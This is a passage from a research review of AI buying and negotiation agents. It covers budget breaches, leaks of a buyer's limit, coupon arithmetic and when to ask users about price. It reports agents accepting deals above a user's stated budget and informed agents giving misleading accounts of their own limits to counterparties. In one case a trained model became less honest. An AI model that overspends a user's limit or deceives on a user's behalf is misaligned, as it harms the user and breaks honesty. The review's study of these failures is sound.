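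## Simulated markets: whether AI buyers keep to a stated limit and keep it secret

Real users rarely state a limit precisely enough to tell whether an agent kept to it. In a simulated market, researchers write the limit into the agent's instructions and have the agent haggle or shop thousands of times, so they can count every purchase above the limit. These simulations have no real user, so they can test what agents do with a stated limit but not whether it is the most a user would pay.

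### Deals above the budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and had nine language models haggle over 50 of them. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. With five budgets for each product, this made 20,250 negotiations. Both sides received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer was instructed to get the lowest possible price, accept only a deal within the budget, and not reveal the budget "unless necessary".

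The budgets ranged from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price could suit both sides, so the agents should not have made a deal.

| Model | Buyer exceeded budget | Seller went below cost | Buyer ever paid more than the retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% | No |
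| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% | No |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% | No |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% | Yes |

No model exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, so all the breaches came from the three lower budgets. If these averages weight the five budgets equally, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its limit about 20 percent of the time at those three levels, and GPT-4.1 nearly 4 percent. GPT-4o read each conversation to decide whether the two sides had agreed and at what price, so some of the rarer breaches may be reading errors.

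Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives an example from this research. A buyer "hoped to spend" $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. The experiment's instructions required buyers to reject anything over budget. By that standard the agent overspent by $400, although "hoped to spend" sounds more like a target price than a limit. The agent followed the instruction to get a discount but broke the more important one about staying within budget.

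### Newer models

All nine of those models are now old. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models, nearly all of them newer, with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model played 1,800 episodes, half as buyer and half as seller, haggling over a single price with a reservation value it was not supposed to cross.

A fixed program chose the other side's moves, and a language model only put them into words. The program could not make or accept an offer beyond its own limit, but if the tested model crossed its limit, the software recorded the breach and let the loss-making deal stand.

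Seven of the 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, finished without a critical violation. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, with violations in 37 of 1,800 episodes (2.06 percent). The rate was 1.50 percent for Grok 4.20 and 1.33 percent for GLM-5.1. These counts include malformed moves and offers beyond the limit that the other side never accepted, so deals beyond the limit may have been rarer. In a third of the episodes, the two sides' limits left no room for a deal unless the tested model broke its own limit. Only one of these 7,800 episodes ended in a deal.

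The improvement is probably due partly to the test format as well as to better models. TERMS-Bench requires each move in a fixed format with the price in its own field, which leaves less room for confusion than a free conversation. GPT-4o-mini, the only model in both tests, went from 0.36 percent to zero, but that change is too small to show how much the format matters.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which a merchant's profit depended on the resale value, handling costs, overheads and what it could earn by walking away. GPT-4o-mini had kept to its limit throughout the main test, but here about a third of the deals it closed lost money. This suggests that a model can keep to a limit it is given and still do badly when it has to work out whether a deal is worth making from several costs.

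### When the agent has to add up the bill

A shopper's limit usually applies to the whole bill. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents with this kind of limit at the Chinese retailer JD.com, using 291 simulated shopping tasks such as equipping a new phone or ordering a meal for a group. The agent had to choose several items that worked together, pick the best legal combination of five or six coupons, and meet a budget that covered delivery.

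Suppose the goods cost 150 yuan. One coupon takes 20 yuan off orders of at least 120, another takes 10 percent off, and delivery costs 5. The shop applies the fixed discount first, so the bill is

(150 − 20) × 0.9 + 5 = 122.

If the user's limit is 120, this basket is too expensive. But an agent that left out the delivery charge would calculate 117, and one that applied the coupons in the wrong order would calculate exactly 120. Either would wrongly find the basket within the limit.

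Li and colleagues tested 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning. When the user stated a cap, 85 percent of the baskets met it. The software scored each basket afterwards and did not block those over the cap. The next table gives results for some of the models, combining tasks with caps and tasks with the other kinds of budget described below.

| Model | Met the budget, with extended reasoning | Met the budget, without it |
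|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.3% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.2% | 74.6% |

GPT-5.5 had no critical violations in TERMS-Bench, where it only had to compare one price with one limit. In the shopping tasks, it missed the budget about one time in seven, even with extended reasoning. Some of those misses were baskets that cost too little, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the shopping tasks gave it more ways to make mistakes. It found the best coupon combination 94 percent of the time with extended reasoning and 39 percent of the time without it.

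More reasoning did not always help. With extended reasoning, Qwen3.6-27B used its calculator only 1.2 times per task, compared with 4.2 times without it, and made more calculation errors. For keeping to a budget, an agent that reliably uses a calculator may be safer than one that reasons at length and does the arithmetic itself.

### What "around 300" means

Each task gave the budget as a cap, an explicit range, or an approximate amount. Li and colleagues set each budget by finding a suitable basket and then allowing about 15 percent either side of its cost. For a basket costing 298.14 yuan, they accepted final payments from 250 to 350 yuan. A user with an explicit range would state both ends, while one with an approximate budget would say "around 300 yuan".

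| How the user stated the budget | Baskets that met it |
|---|---|
| Explicit range | 87% |
| Cap | 85% |
| "Around" an amount | 49% |

A formula assigned the wording effectively at random, and the range and "around" tasks allowed the same margins, so the difference between 87 and 49 percent must come mainly from the wording. In the "around" tasks, 36 percent of baskets cost too little, which suggests that agents often treated the amount as a ceiling and tried to stay well below it.

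It is less clear whether this harms the user. To set the 15 percent margin, Li and colleagues asked 35 people for the lowest and highest payments they would still call "about" a given amount. The median answers were 17 percent below it and 13 percent above. But someone who wouldn't call 240 yuan "about 300" might still be pleased to pay 240. The requests also included an instruction to make the best use of coupons, which gave the agents another reason to look for a low total.

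How an agent should treat an approximate price depends on what the user meant by it. If B asks for a grinder for "around $80" because that is what a sturdy one costs, a flimsy one for $50 is a bad purchase. If $80 is the price she expects to pay but she would go to $95, an agent that treats $80 as a ceiling will reject an $85 grinder that she would have wanted. If $80 is the most she would pay, the benchmark's margin would allow the agent to overspend. An approximate amount does not state a reservation value, so before buying, the agent should ask B for the most she would pay and whether she would mind something much cheaper.

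### Paying too much without breaking the limit

Zhu and colleagues gave some AI buyers a budget 20 percent above the retail price. As with eBay's fixed-price listings, a buyer shouldn't pay more than retail if she can get the item elsewhere at that price. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than retail. GPT-4o-mini was the best of the nine models at staying within its budget, so checking only whether buyers stayed within budget would have missed its overpayments.

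In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often began when the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and the buyer's agent answered. The seller then raised its price toward that amount, and the agent accepted without objecting, although its instructions included the retail price.

Agents with larger budgets also got smaller discounts. The highest average discount for any budget was nearly nine percentage points above the lowest. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents bargain less hard when they have more to spend. But part of the gap is unavoidable, because any deal within a budget below the retail price has to include a discount. Comparing a budget at the retail price with one 20 percent above it avoids this problem, because neither requires a discount.

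The choice of model also affects the price a buyer pays within the limit. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, three weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more as buyers than DeepSeek-R1 did. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro both closed nearly every possible deal, but Claude kept 70 percent of the possible gain in the deals it closed and Doubao kept 52 percent. If those shares applied to B, whose limit is $80, and a seller who would accept $40, she would pay about $52 with Claude and $59 with Doubao. Both prices are far below her limit, so a record of breaches would not show this difference.

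### Guessing the limit from a conversation

A seller may be able to estimate a buyer's limit even if the agent never states a number. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent shop for wireless headphones in conversations of up to four turns. The simulated shop had five products, priced from $49.99 to $399.99.

In one version, the agent's instructions gave a maximum budget and told it to keep the number strictly confidential. In the other, the instructions described the customer without giving a number. Alavi and Nozari wrote six descriptions to match limits from $50 to $500. The $50 customer was a graduate student on a very tight budget, the $200 customer was a consultant who traveled often, and the $500 customer was an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on equipment.

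Another agent then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. It could see any prices mentioned in the conversation, but it did not have the shop's price list or the intended limit. Each figure in the table is an average over 60 conversations.

| Intended limit | Estimate when the agent had a description | Estimate when the agent had a confidential number |
|---|---|---|
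| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

Alavi and Nozari summarize each column by its slope, the rise in the estimate for each extra dollar of intended limit. With descriptions the slope was 1.00, so a limit $100 higher raised the estimate by about $100. With confidential numbers the slope was 0.21, so the same increase raised it by about $21. Even the confidential numbers leaked a little, since the average estimate for the $500 buyers was twice the average for the $50 buyers.

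They argue that an agent reveals the limit by shopping the way its customer would. The student's agent asks whether a better pair is worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asks about sound formats and doesn't object to a price of $399.99. To check whether the estimates came only from phrases such as "tight budget", they rewrote the descriptions without any words about money, and the slope fell only to 0.85. They also had a model remove details about the customer's job, possessions and way of life from the original conversations, and the slope was still 0.93.

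### Real limits or shared stereotypes

Alavi and Nozari chose the intended limits themselves, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then played the buyer's agent, the seller and the estimator. The slope of 1.00 therefore shows that the model's assumptions about what an audiophile would pay matched theirs, and that the limit could still be estimated after a short conversation between copies of the same model. It does not show that a seller could read a real customer's limit this accurately, because nobody asked an actual graduate student or audiophile what they would pay.

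Real people with the same description have different limits. Let m be the typical limit for a description and e the amount by which a particular customer differs from it, so that her true limit is r = m + e. If the conversation reveals m perfectly but nothing about e, and the two are unrelated, the slope of the estimate on the true limit is

Var(m) / (Var(m) + Var(e)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies from customer to customer. In the experiment every customer had exactly the limit assigned to her description, so e was zero. If descriptions explained only half the variation in real limits, the slope would be 0.5 even with a perfect reading of every description.

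In Alavi and Nozari's results, the estimates depend heavily on how the customer is described. They wrote three descriptions of a $300 customer, and the average estimates were $290 for an investment analyst, $386 for a music enthusiast and $480 for an audio engineer. Personal details were also not fully removed. One $100 buyer still asked for "nothing too fancy", and a $500 buyer still wanted headphones for "serious listening". A human shopper would give a shop assistant much the same clues, and the experiment had no human shoppers for comparison.

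The two versions differed in more than whether the agent had a number. The agents with a number had no customer to portray and were told to keep the number secret, while the agents with a description were not told to be discreet. A real user might give both a description and a limit, but Alavi and Nozari did not test that combination. They conclude that privacy instructions cannot stop this kind of leakage, but they edited the conversations afterwards instead of telling an agent to ask every seller the same neutral questions. Such an instruction might reduce the leakage but make the agent somewhat worse at finding the right product.

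Buyers in the shop could also keep their budget secret more easily, because the seller was instructed not to ask about it unless the buyer brought it up. Zhu and colleagues' sellers did ask, and many buyers answered. Those buyers also had looser instructions, which allowed them to reveal the budget if necessary.

A stereotype about buyers can earn a seller money even though it will misjudge many individuals, much as knowing that a buyer is keen helps someone selling a house. Alavi and Nozari didn't measure such effects, because their shop had fixed prices and could offer a discount of at most 10 percent.

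### What sellers did with a known limit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested a complete leak by telling the seller the buyer's exact limit. Their agents bargained over cheap groceries and household goods, not cars. They played a version of the split-the-difference game from bargaining theory, with up to six rounds in which each side sent a price and a message. The buyer's limit was always higher than the seller's, so a deal was always worthwhile. An agent that wasn't told the other side's limit knew only the range it came from.

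Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself 80 times under each condition. The table shows the buyer's average share of the possible gain, counting failed deals as zero.

| Model | Neither side knows the other's limit | Only the seller knows the other's limit | Only the buyer knows the other's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% | 35% |
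| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% | 35% |

With all five models, the buyer did better when the seller knew her limit, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's shares, B would pay about $59 for the grinder if neither side knew the other's limit and about $52 if the seller knew hers.

The opening offers help explain this. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened with a price beyond it in about two thirds of the trials. Informed agents opened more gently and conceded more. TERMS-Bench found a similar weakness when Zhang and colleagues gave models the correct probabilities for the other side's limit, urgency and bargaining stance. Having these probabilities closed only 1 percent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of a computed best strategy.

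The informed agents tended to be misleading about their own limits. A GPT-5.2 judge scored how truthfully each one described its limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness even against its own interest. When only one side was informed, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the judge's description of "misleading but technically true". In one conversation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". The uninformed agents were mildly trusting, but the misleading claims did not win the informed agents better prices. A second judge model gave different scores but ranked the experiments in almost the same order.

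Users might disagree about whether they want their own agents to do this. Offering $60 when the limit is $80 is ordinary bargaining, but telling the seller that $60 is the most B can pay is a false statement made on her behalf. B may not want that, especially if the seller is a neighbor.

These results are a poor reason to leave a limit unprotected. The sellers were general-purpose models with simple instructions, and a company that sells thousands of items has good reason to train something better. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its financial gain, it got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, the two bargained aggressively, which favored the seller and left both sides with less in total than before. A seller could also use a language model only to estimate the buyer's limit, then use an ordinary pricing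 program to set the price slightly below it.

### What a check outside the model would stop

A separate program that checks each purchase against the user's cap would have blocked the $900 iPhone and the over-budget deals in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. It would also catch arithmetic errors in a basket if it used the shop's final bill, including delivery, instead of the agent's total.

The user's limit has to be checked before the agent commits her to a deal, so the agent's acceptance should go through the same check as its payment. If the agent accepts a price of $900 in a chat and the payment program then blocks any payment over $500, the user keeps her money but may have a dispute with a seller who believes they have a deal.

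| Failure | Would a payment cap stop it? | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a price above the limit | Yes | – |
| Miscalculating coupons or delivery | Yes, if the cap applies to the final bill | – |
| Paying more than the retail price, within the cap | No | Comparing the price with other sellers' prices |
| Conceding too much, within the cap | No | A better negotiating model or strategy |
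| Buying something too cheap for an "around" request | No | Asking what the user meant |
| Stating the limit in a message | No | Withholding the number from the model |
| Revealing a likely limit through shopping behavior | No | Giving the model a less detailed description |
| Making false claims to the seller | No | Reviewing messages before they go out |

Withholding the limit from the model is a stronger protection than telling the model to keep it secret, because the model can't repeat a number it was never given. The outside program could store B's $80 limit and report to the agent only whether a particular price is acceptable. But if the agent accepts the first price the program allows, a seller who starts at $100 and comes down $5 at a time will sell at exactly $80, without learning that this was B's limit. The agent would still need a bargaining strategy that doesn't depend on the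 limit, such as making offers based on what similar grinders have sold for.

Alavi and Nozari suggest protections against the subtler leakage, including an intermediary that turns a personal description into a generic request before the shopping agent sees it. "A graduate student who studies in the library" might become "comfortable headphones with a long battery life". The seller would learn less about the customer, but the agent would also have less information about what she would like. If she would pay extra for headphones that fold up to fit in a crowded backpack, the agent might not look for them.

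## Inferring the limit instead of asking: theory and tests

Many shopping requests include no price. The agent can ask the user for her limit or estimate it from her past behavior. Past purchases are a weak guide to that limit.

### What a purchase reveals

Suppose B's agent finds in her order history that she once paid $70 for a coffee grinder. If she bought it knowingly, her limit that day was at least $70. It could have been $71 or $200, since she would have paid $70 either way. A refusal gives an upper bound. If she looked at a $120 grinder and left because of the price, her limit for that one was below $120. The two records put her limit between $70 and $120, but only if both grinders were worth the same to her and her alternatives hadn't changed.

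Alternatives often do change. The bidder who valued the item at $100 entered $85 because she expected another auction the following week. If an agent took $85 as her limit for the last copy on the market, it would stop $15 too low.

When an agent estimates B's limit from past purchases, it should also leave out those it made without asking. If it buys a grinder for $95 on a guess and counts the purchase as evidence that B will pay $95, it is learning from its own guess. Purchases give only lower bounds on the limit, so this error raises the estimate.

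### Bounds from auction records

Economists who study auctions have the same difficulty. Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, show how much they can infer about bidders' limits in open ascending auctions from two weak assumptions: nobody bids more than she is willing to pay, and nobody lets a rival win at a price she would have been willing to beat. Bidders may otherwise raise the price in jumps, stay silent for a while or stop well below their limits.

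These assumptions give a range for each losing bidder's limit. If C's highest bid was $55 and the item sold for $66 with a $1 increment, her limit was at least $55 and at most $67. The winner's bid gives only a lower bound.

With many auctions, the analyst can also bound the distribution of limits among bidders. Suppose each auction has three bidders whose limits are independent, and let F be the share of all bidders with limits of $80 or less. The second-highest limit in an auction is $80 or less when at least two of the three limits are, which has probability

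3F² − 2F³.

The analyst doesn't see the second-highest limit, but it can't be below the second-highest bid or above the winning bid plus one increment. Suppose the second-highest bid is $80 or less in 50 percent of auctions, and the winning bid plus one increment is $80 or less in 35 percent. The probability above, that the second-highest limit is $80 or less, must then be between 35 and 50 percent, so F at $80 is between about 40 and 50 percent. Repeating this at every price gives upper and lower curves for the whole distribution.

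If each bidder drops out exactly at her limit, as in the textbook model, the two curves coincide. *Identification of Standard Auction Models* (Athey and Haile, 2001) had already shown that sale prices alone are enough to recover the distribution of bidders' limits in the simplest version of that model. But Haile and Tamer find that when bidders depart from the model in seemingly small ways, methods that rely on it can give answers outside Haile and Tamer's bounds.

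A seller can use such bounds directly, because one reserve price applies to every bidder. Haile and Tamer, for example, use them to evaluate reserve prices in US Forest Service timber auctions. B's agent needs B's own limit, and knowing that 40 to 50 percent of bidders stop bidding by $80 gives it only a starting estimate for her.

Both assumptions can fail online. Haile and Tamer name auctions with fixed deadlines as an exception to the second. In the earlier example, C had bid $55 and would have gone to $75, but B sniped her at $56, so the method would put her limit between $55 and $57. Overbidding, which was common in Kagel and Levin's laboratory auctions, violates the first assumption.

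If the lower curve comes out above the upper one by more than sampling error, something in the model must be wrong, perhaps the assumption that bidders' values are independent. Chesher and Rosen (2017), in *Incomplete English Auction Models with Heterogeneity*, keep the two assumptions about bidding but drop the requirement that values be independent and private.

### Preferences or mistakes

The first of those assumptions excludes one kind of mistake from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about someone's preferences without any assumption about her mistakes. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. The observer sees only her policy π, meaning what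 she does in each situation. Every pair that satisfies

p(R) = π

fits the evidence equally well.

Suppose B buys a grinder for $95. Her limit may be above $95, in which case she chose well. It may be $80, and she got carried away. Or she may want to waste her money but be so bad at it that she usually buys well. We can extend each explanation to fit everything B would ever do. More data wouldn't show which is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her behavior in every situation. They prove in one line that for any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces her policy π.

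Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the last story, absurd as it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both B's wants and her planning lengthens the program by only two minus signs. Some useless explanations are shorter than the sensible one. For example, the explanation that B wants nothing and simply behaves as she does requires a description of her behavior but no separate account of her wants and biases. This part of the argument is less formal than the rest, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

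An agent therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which settle what counts as a mistake and can't come from observation alone. One such assumption is that B would not knowingly pay more than the shop charges for an identical grinder. Another common one is that people usually choose what is better for them but make random errors. That works if the errors are random. If B always forgets the $10 shipping charge, the agent will infer a limit about $10 too high, however many of her purchases it averages.

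This is less discouraging for someone building a shopping agent than it sounds. People interpret one another's purchases all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann take the frequent agreement in these judgments as a sign that people share many normative assumptions. Asking doesn't avoid the problem, because typing "$80" is also behavior, and B's answer might reflect her limit, her target price or a number she has just seen. But to interpret her answer, the agent only has to assume that she understood the question and meant what she typed, and it can check this with a follow-up question.

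### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the agent estimates that B's limit for a grinder is equally likely to be anywhere from $80 to $140, and it has found one for $100. Her expected limit is $110, so buying without asking gains her $10 on average. But there is a one-in-three chance that the price is above her limit.

If the agent asks first and she answers correctly, it buys only in the other two thirds of cases. Her average gain in those is $20, or $13.33 across all cases. Asking is therefore worth $3.33, and the agent should ask if she would pay less than that to avoid the trouble of answering.

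| Price | Average gain if the agent buys unasked | Chance that the price is above her limit | Average gain if it asks first | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $20 | 1 in 6 | $20.83 | $0.83 |
| $100 | $10 | 1 in 3 | $13.33 | $3.33 |
| $110 | $0 | 1 in 2 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| $120 | −$10 | 2 in 3 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| $130 | −$20 | 5 in 6 | $0.83 | $0.83 |

At $120 and $130, an agent that couldn't ask should not buy, so the last column compares asking with a gain of zero. In general, if the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from L to H and the price p is below the midpoint, asking is worth

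(p − L)² / 2(H − L).

Above the midpoint, H − p replaces p − L. If B would pay $2 to avoid a question, the agent should buy without asking up to about $95, ask her between $95 and $125, and decline at higher prices.

A question may cost much less than $2. If B needs ten seconds to answer and values her time at $30 an hour, answering costs her about eight cents. The bigger problems are probably the interruption, the risk that a seller won't wait, and careless answers after many questions.

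Careless answers reduce the value of asking. If B approves half of the purchases she should refuse, asking at $100 is worth $1.67 instead of $3.33. If she wrongly refuses one in five of the purchases she should approve and wrongly approves one in five of those she should refuse, asking is worth nothing.

The value of asking also depends on the consequences of a wrong purchase. If she can return the grinder for $8 in postage, she never loses more than $8, and asking is worth only $2.13. If an unauthorized overpayment bothers her three times as much as missing an equal gain, asking is worth $10.

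All these figures assume that the agent's belief is right. Suppose that B's limits for such grinders range from $60 to $120. At a price of $100, on average, buying without asking loses her $10 and asking first gains her $3.33. Asking is therefore worth $13.33, four times what the agent calculated. An overconfident agent will ask too rarely, and it can't discover this from a calculation that assumes its own estimate is right.

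Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, extend this reasoning to negotiations, where the agent also doesn't know what the other side will accept. Their example is a household trading energy with a neighbor. Suppose, in a dollar version of this example, that the agent can propose two deals, one after the other. The first is worth $70 to the user, and the neighbor would accept it with probability 0.8. The second is worth between $50 and $100 to her, with all values equally likely, and the neighbor would accept it with probability 0.5.

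If the agent doesn't ask, it should propose the second deal first, because that deal is worth $75 on average, and keep the other in reserve. The user's expected gain is then $65.50. The agent could instead ask whether the second deal is worth more than $75 to her. If she says yes, it keeps the same order. If she says no, the second deal's average value drops to $62.50, and the agent should start with the first. Asking raises her expected gain to $67, so the question is worth $1.50.

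If the first deal had been worth $60, neither answer would have changed the order, so the question would have been useless, however unsure the agent was. An agent that asks about whatever it is most uncertain about can therefore waste the user's time.

In Baarslag and Kaisers' method, the agent makes this comparison for every available question and asks the best one if its value outweighs the burden of asking it. The agent considers only the next question, because working through every possible sequence of questions and answers is generally infeasible. In Baarslag and Gerding's *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, the agent decides at each stage how much more to ask, so it doesn't have to settle everything before bargaining begins.

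Selective questions help most when purchases depend on one another. *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (Hudson and Sandholm, 2002) studied auctions in which people bid on bundles of items. With well-chosen questions, the auctioneer needed a smaller fraction of bidders' full valuations as the number of items grew. The paper also introduced a type of question that bidders can answer approximately at first and refine only if the auctioneer needs more detail.

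### What models choose when nobody names a price

When an agent has no limit and doesn't ask for one, the tendencies of its language model affect how much the user spends. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured those tendencies in 28 models. Each model chose among rooms at 179 real New York hotels, two or three at a time, with no information about the traveler. One task offered a three-star hotel for $148 with a review score of 8.0 and a four-star hotel for $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cheaper room, while Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one.

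Kireyev fitted a statistical model to each language model's choices, which gives a weight to every feature of a room. The weights imply how much more the model would pay for one extra point of review score on a ten-point scale. At a price of $250 a night, the amount is

$250 × (weight on review score) / (size of the weight on log price).

| Model | Implied payment for one review point |
|---|---|
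| Gemma2 9B | $68 |
| GPT-5.4 | $107 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $500 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,071 |

The median was $269 among the 20 models with reliable estimates. Kireyev converted studies of human travelers to the same scale and got values between $0 and about $61, though their methods differed and no people have done the PriceBench tasks. On identical pairs of rooms, GPT-5.4 booked at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, so a user who names no budget could pay $146 more a night depending on which model her agent runs on.

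A more capable model doesn't reliably solve this. More capable models chose more consistently, but their capability didn't predict how they traded price against quality. Five of the small models mostly ignored the rooms' features and took the first room listed 88 to 100 percent of the time.

These payments are not reservation values, because every task required the model to book one of the rooms. The choices show what it would pay for a better room, but not the price at which it would have booked none. The dollar amounts also changed with the prompt, more than the ranking of the models did. When Phi-4 Mini had to reason before answering, the amount fell from $1,020 to $147, and a mild description of a client raised Gemma2 9B's amount from $70 to $215.

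In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found similar differences in ordinary shopping. They showed agents eight products on a mock store page and told them to choose what would suit "a typical person". Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit fitness watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked it about 25 percent of the time.

Position affected the agents' choices even between identical products. Allouah and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as the same product directly below it, and that GPT-4.1 was about three times as likely to choose from the first column as from any other. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference.

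Some agents also failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical listings. When one listing was 1 percent cheaper than the rest, GPT-4o missed it in a quarter of trials and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in more than 63 percent. Newer models made fewer such mistakes, and all the models in that study are now old. But an update can also change which options an agent favors without improving its choices. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top one. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports that psychological nudges of the kind that influence human shoppers also shift agents' choices substantially.

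Even without these quirks, an agent would have only a typical person's preferences to work from. In the research Kireyev reviews, price sensitivity varies severalfold between households, so any single default will be wrong for many of them.

### Predicting one person's line

A more ambitious approach is to build a model meant to choose as a particular person would, which researchers sometimes call a "digital twin". In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested a narrow version of this idea by examining whether software can predict when a given person would let an agent buy without checking first.

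The study used 270 shopping cases based on real customer reviews, two thirds about clothing and one third about hotels. Each case gave the shopper's history, her request, a product, its price relative to her ceiling, the return policy and the availability. Fifteen annotators played the shopper and decided whether the agent could buy automatically, had to confirm first, or must not buy. Sixteen language models acted as the agent in the same kinds of cases, under standing instructions that ranged from buying only if certain to just buying the best match.

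Under the neutral and permissive instructions, price had almost no effect on the models' decisions as long as it was below the ceiling. They went ahead with the purchase in 91 to 99 percent of otherwise favorable cases, whether the price was 12 or 90 percent of the ceiling. At 120 percent, they went ahead in 0.4 percent of cases. They therefore followed a stated limit almost perfectly, in a format that listed the price and the limit side by side. Only the two most cautious instructions made them buy less often as the price approached the ceiling.

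People were much more cautious. Even when the product suited the shopper, the information was complete, the price was normal and she could return the item, they withheld automatic purchase in 37 of 63 labels, usually preferring to confirm first. This fits a consumer survey cited by Shimizu and colleagues, in which 74 percent of respondents would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase alone.

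An auto-purchase line differs from a reservation value. B may be glad to pay $90 for a grinder and still want to see it first. One reason for the gap, from the calculation above, is that an agent unsure of her limit should start asking well before the price reaches its best estimate of that limit. Other reasons are unrelated to price. The annotators became more cautious when the sale was final or when the reviews left the shopper's main concern unanswered.

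Shimizu and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical rule to each annotator's labels and tested it on that person's remaining cases. After 30 to 40 labels, the rule's median accuracy in predicting whether the annotator would allow automatic purchase was 0.79, with individual accuracies ranging from 0.61 to 0.93. In a harder test with all three answers, rules based on a person's own labels had a median accuracy of about 0.72, while rules based on everyone else's labels scored between 0.30 and 0.68.

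A rule that always asked would also often be right, so an accuracy of 0.79 is less impressive than it sounds. The next table compares that rule with a refined version of the method, which also uses some information from the other annotators.

| | Clothing | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Never buy automatically | about 75% | about 50% |
| Best single combination of model and instruction | 71% | 58% |
| Rule fitted to the person's own labels | 86% | 81% |

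The first row follows from how often the annotators allowed automatic purchase, about 25 percent of the time for clothing and 50 percent for hotels. The personal rule improves on that row in both categories, and by much more for hotels. But when the refined rules chose to buy automatically, the person had allowed it only about 64 percent of the time, so an agent following such a rule would overreach in more than a third of its automatic purchases.

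A rule fitted to clothing didn't work for hotels, or the reverse. With the three possible answers, it was right 31 or 32 percent of the time in the other domain, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 83 to 91 percent within its own. That test used a single annotator, a member of the research team, because nobody else had labeled enough cases.

In a separate test, Shimizu and colleagues turned each person's rule into a short written policy and gave it to the models. In cases where the person had not allowed automatic purchase, GPT-5.5 bought 51 percent of the time without the policy and 17 percent with it. All sixteen models improved, but they also missed 36 percent of the purchases that the person would have allowed, up from 15 percent. The policies came from the same cases that the models then handled, so the test shows that models can largely follow a personal rule, but not whether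 the rule would suit new purchases.

The annotators came from the researchers' professional and academic circles and played shoppers described in written profiles, with none of their own money at stake. They agreed little, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they disagreed most about price and how well the product suited the shopper. Some of that disagreement must reflect real differences between people, since random answers could not have been predicted from a person's other answers. However, nobody labeled the same case twice, so the study can't show how stable anyone's judgments are.

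The labels were answers to questions, so this also isn't a test of inference from behavior. The method replaces many questions during shopping with a few dozen beforehand. At ten seconds each, 40 labels would take a little under seven minutes, and the user would have to repeat the labeling for each kind of purchase.

### Where an estimate is good enough

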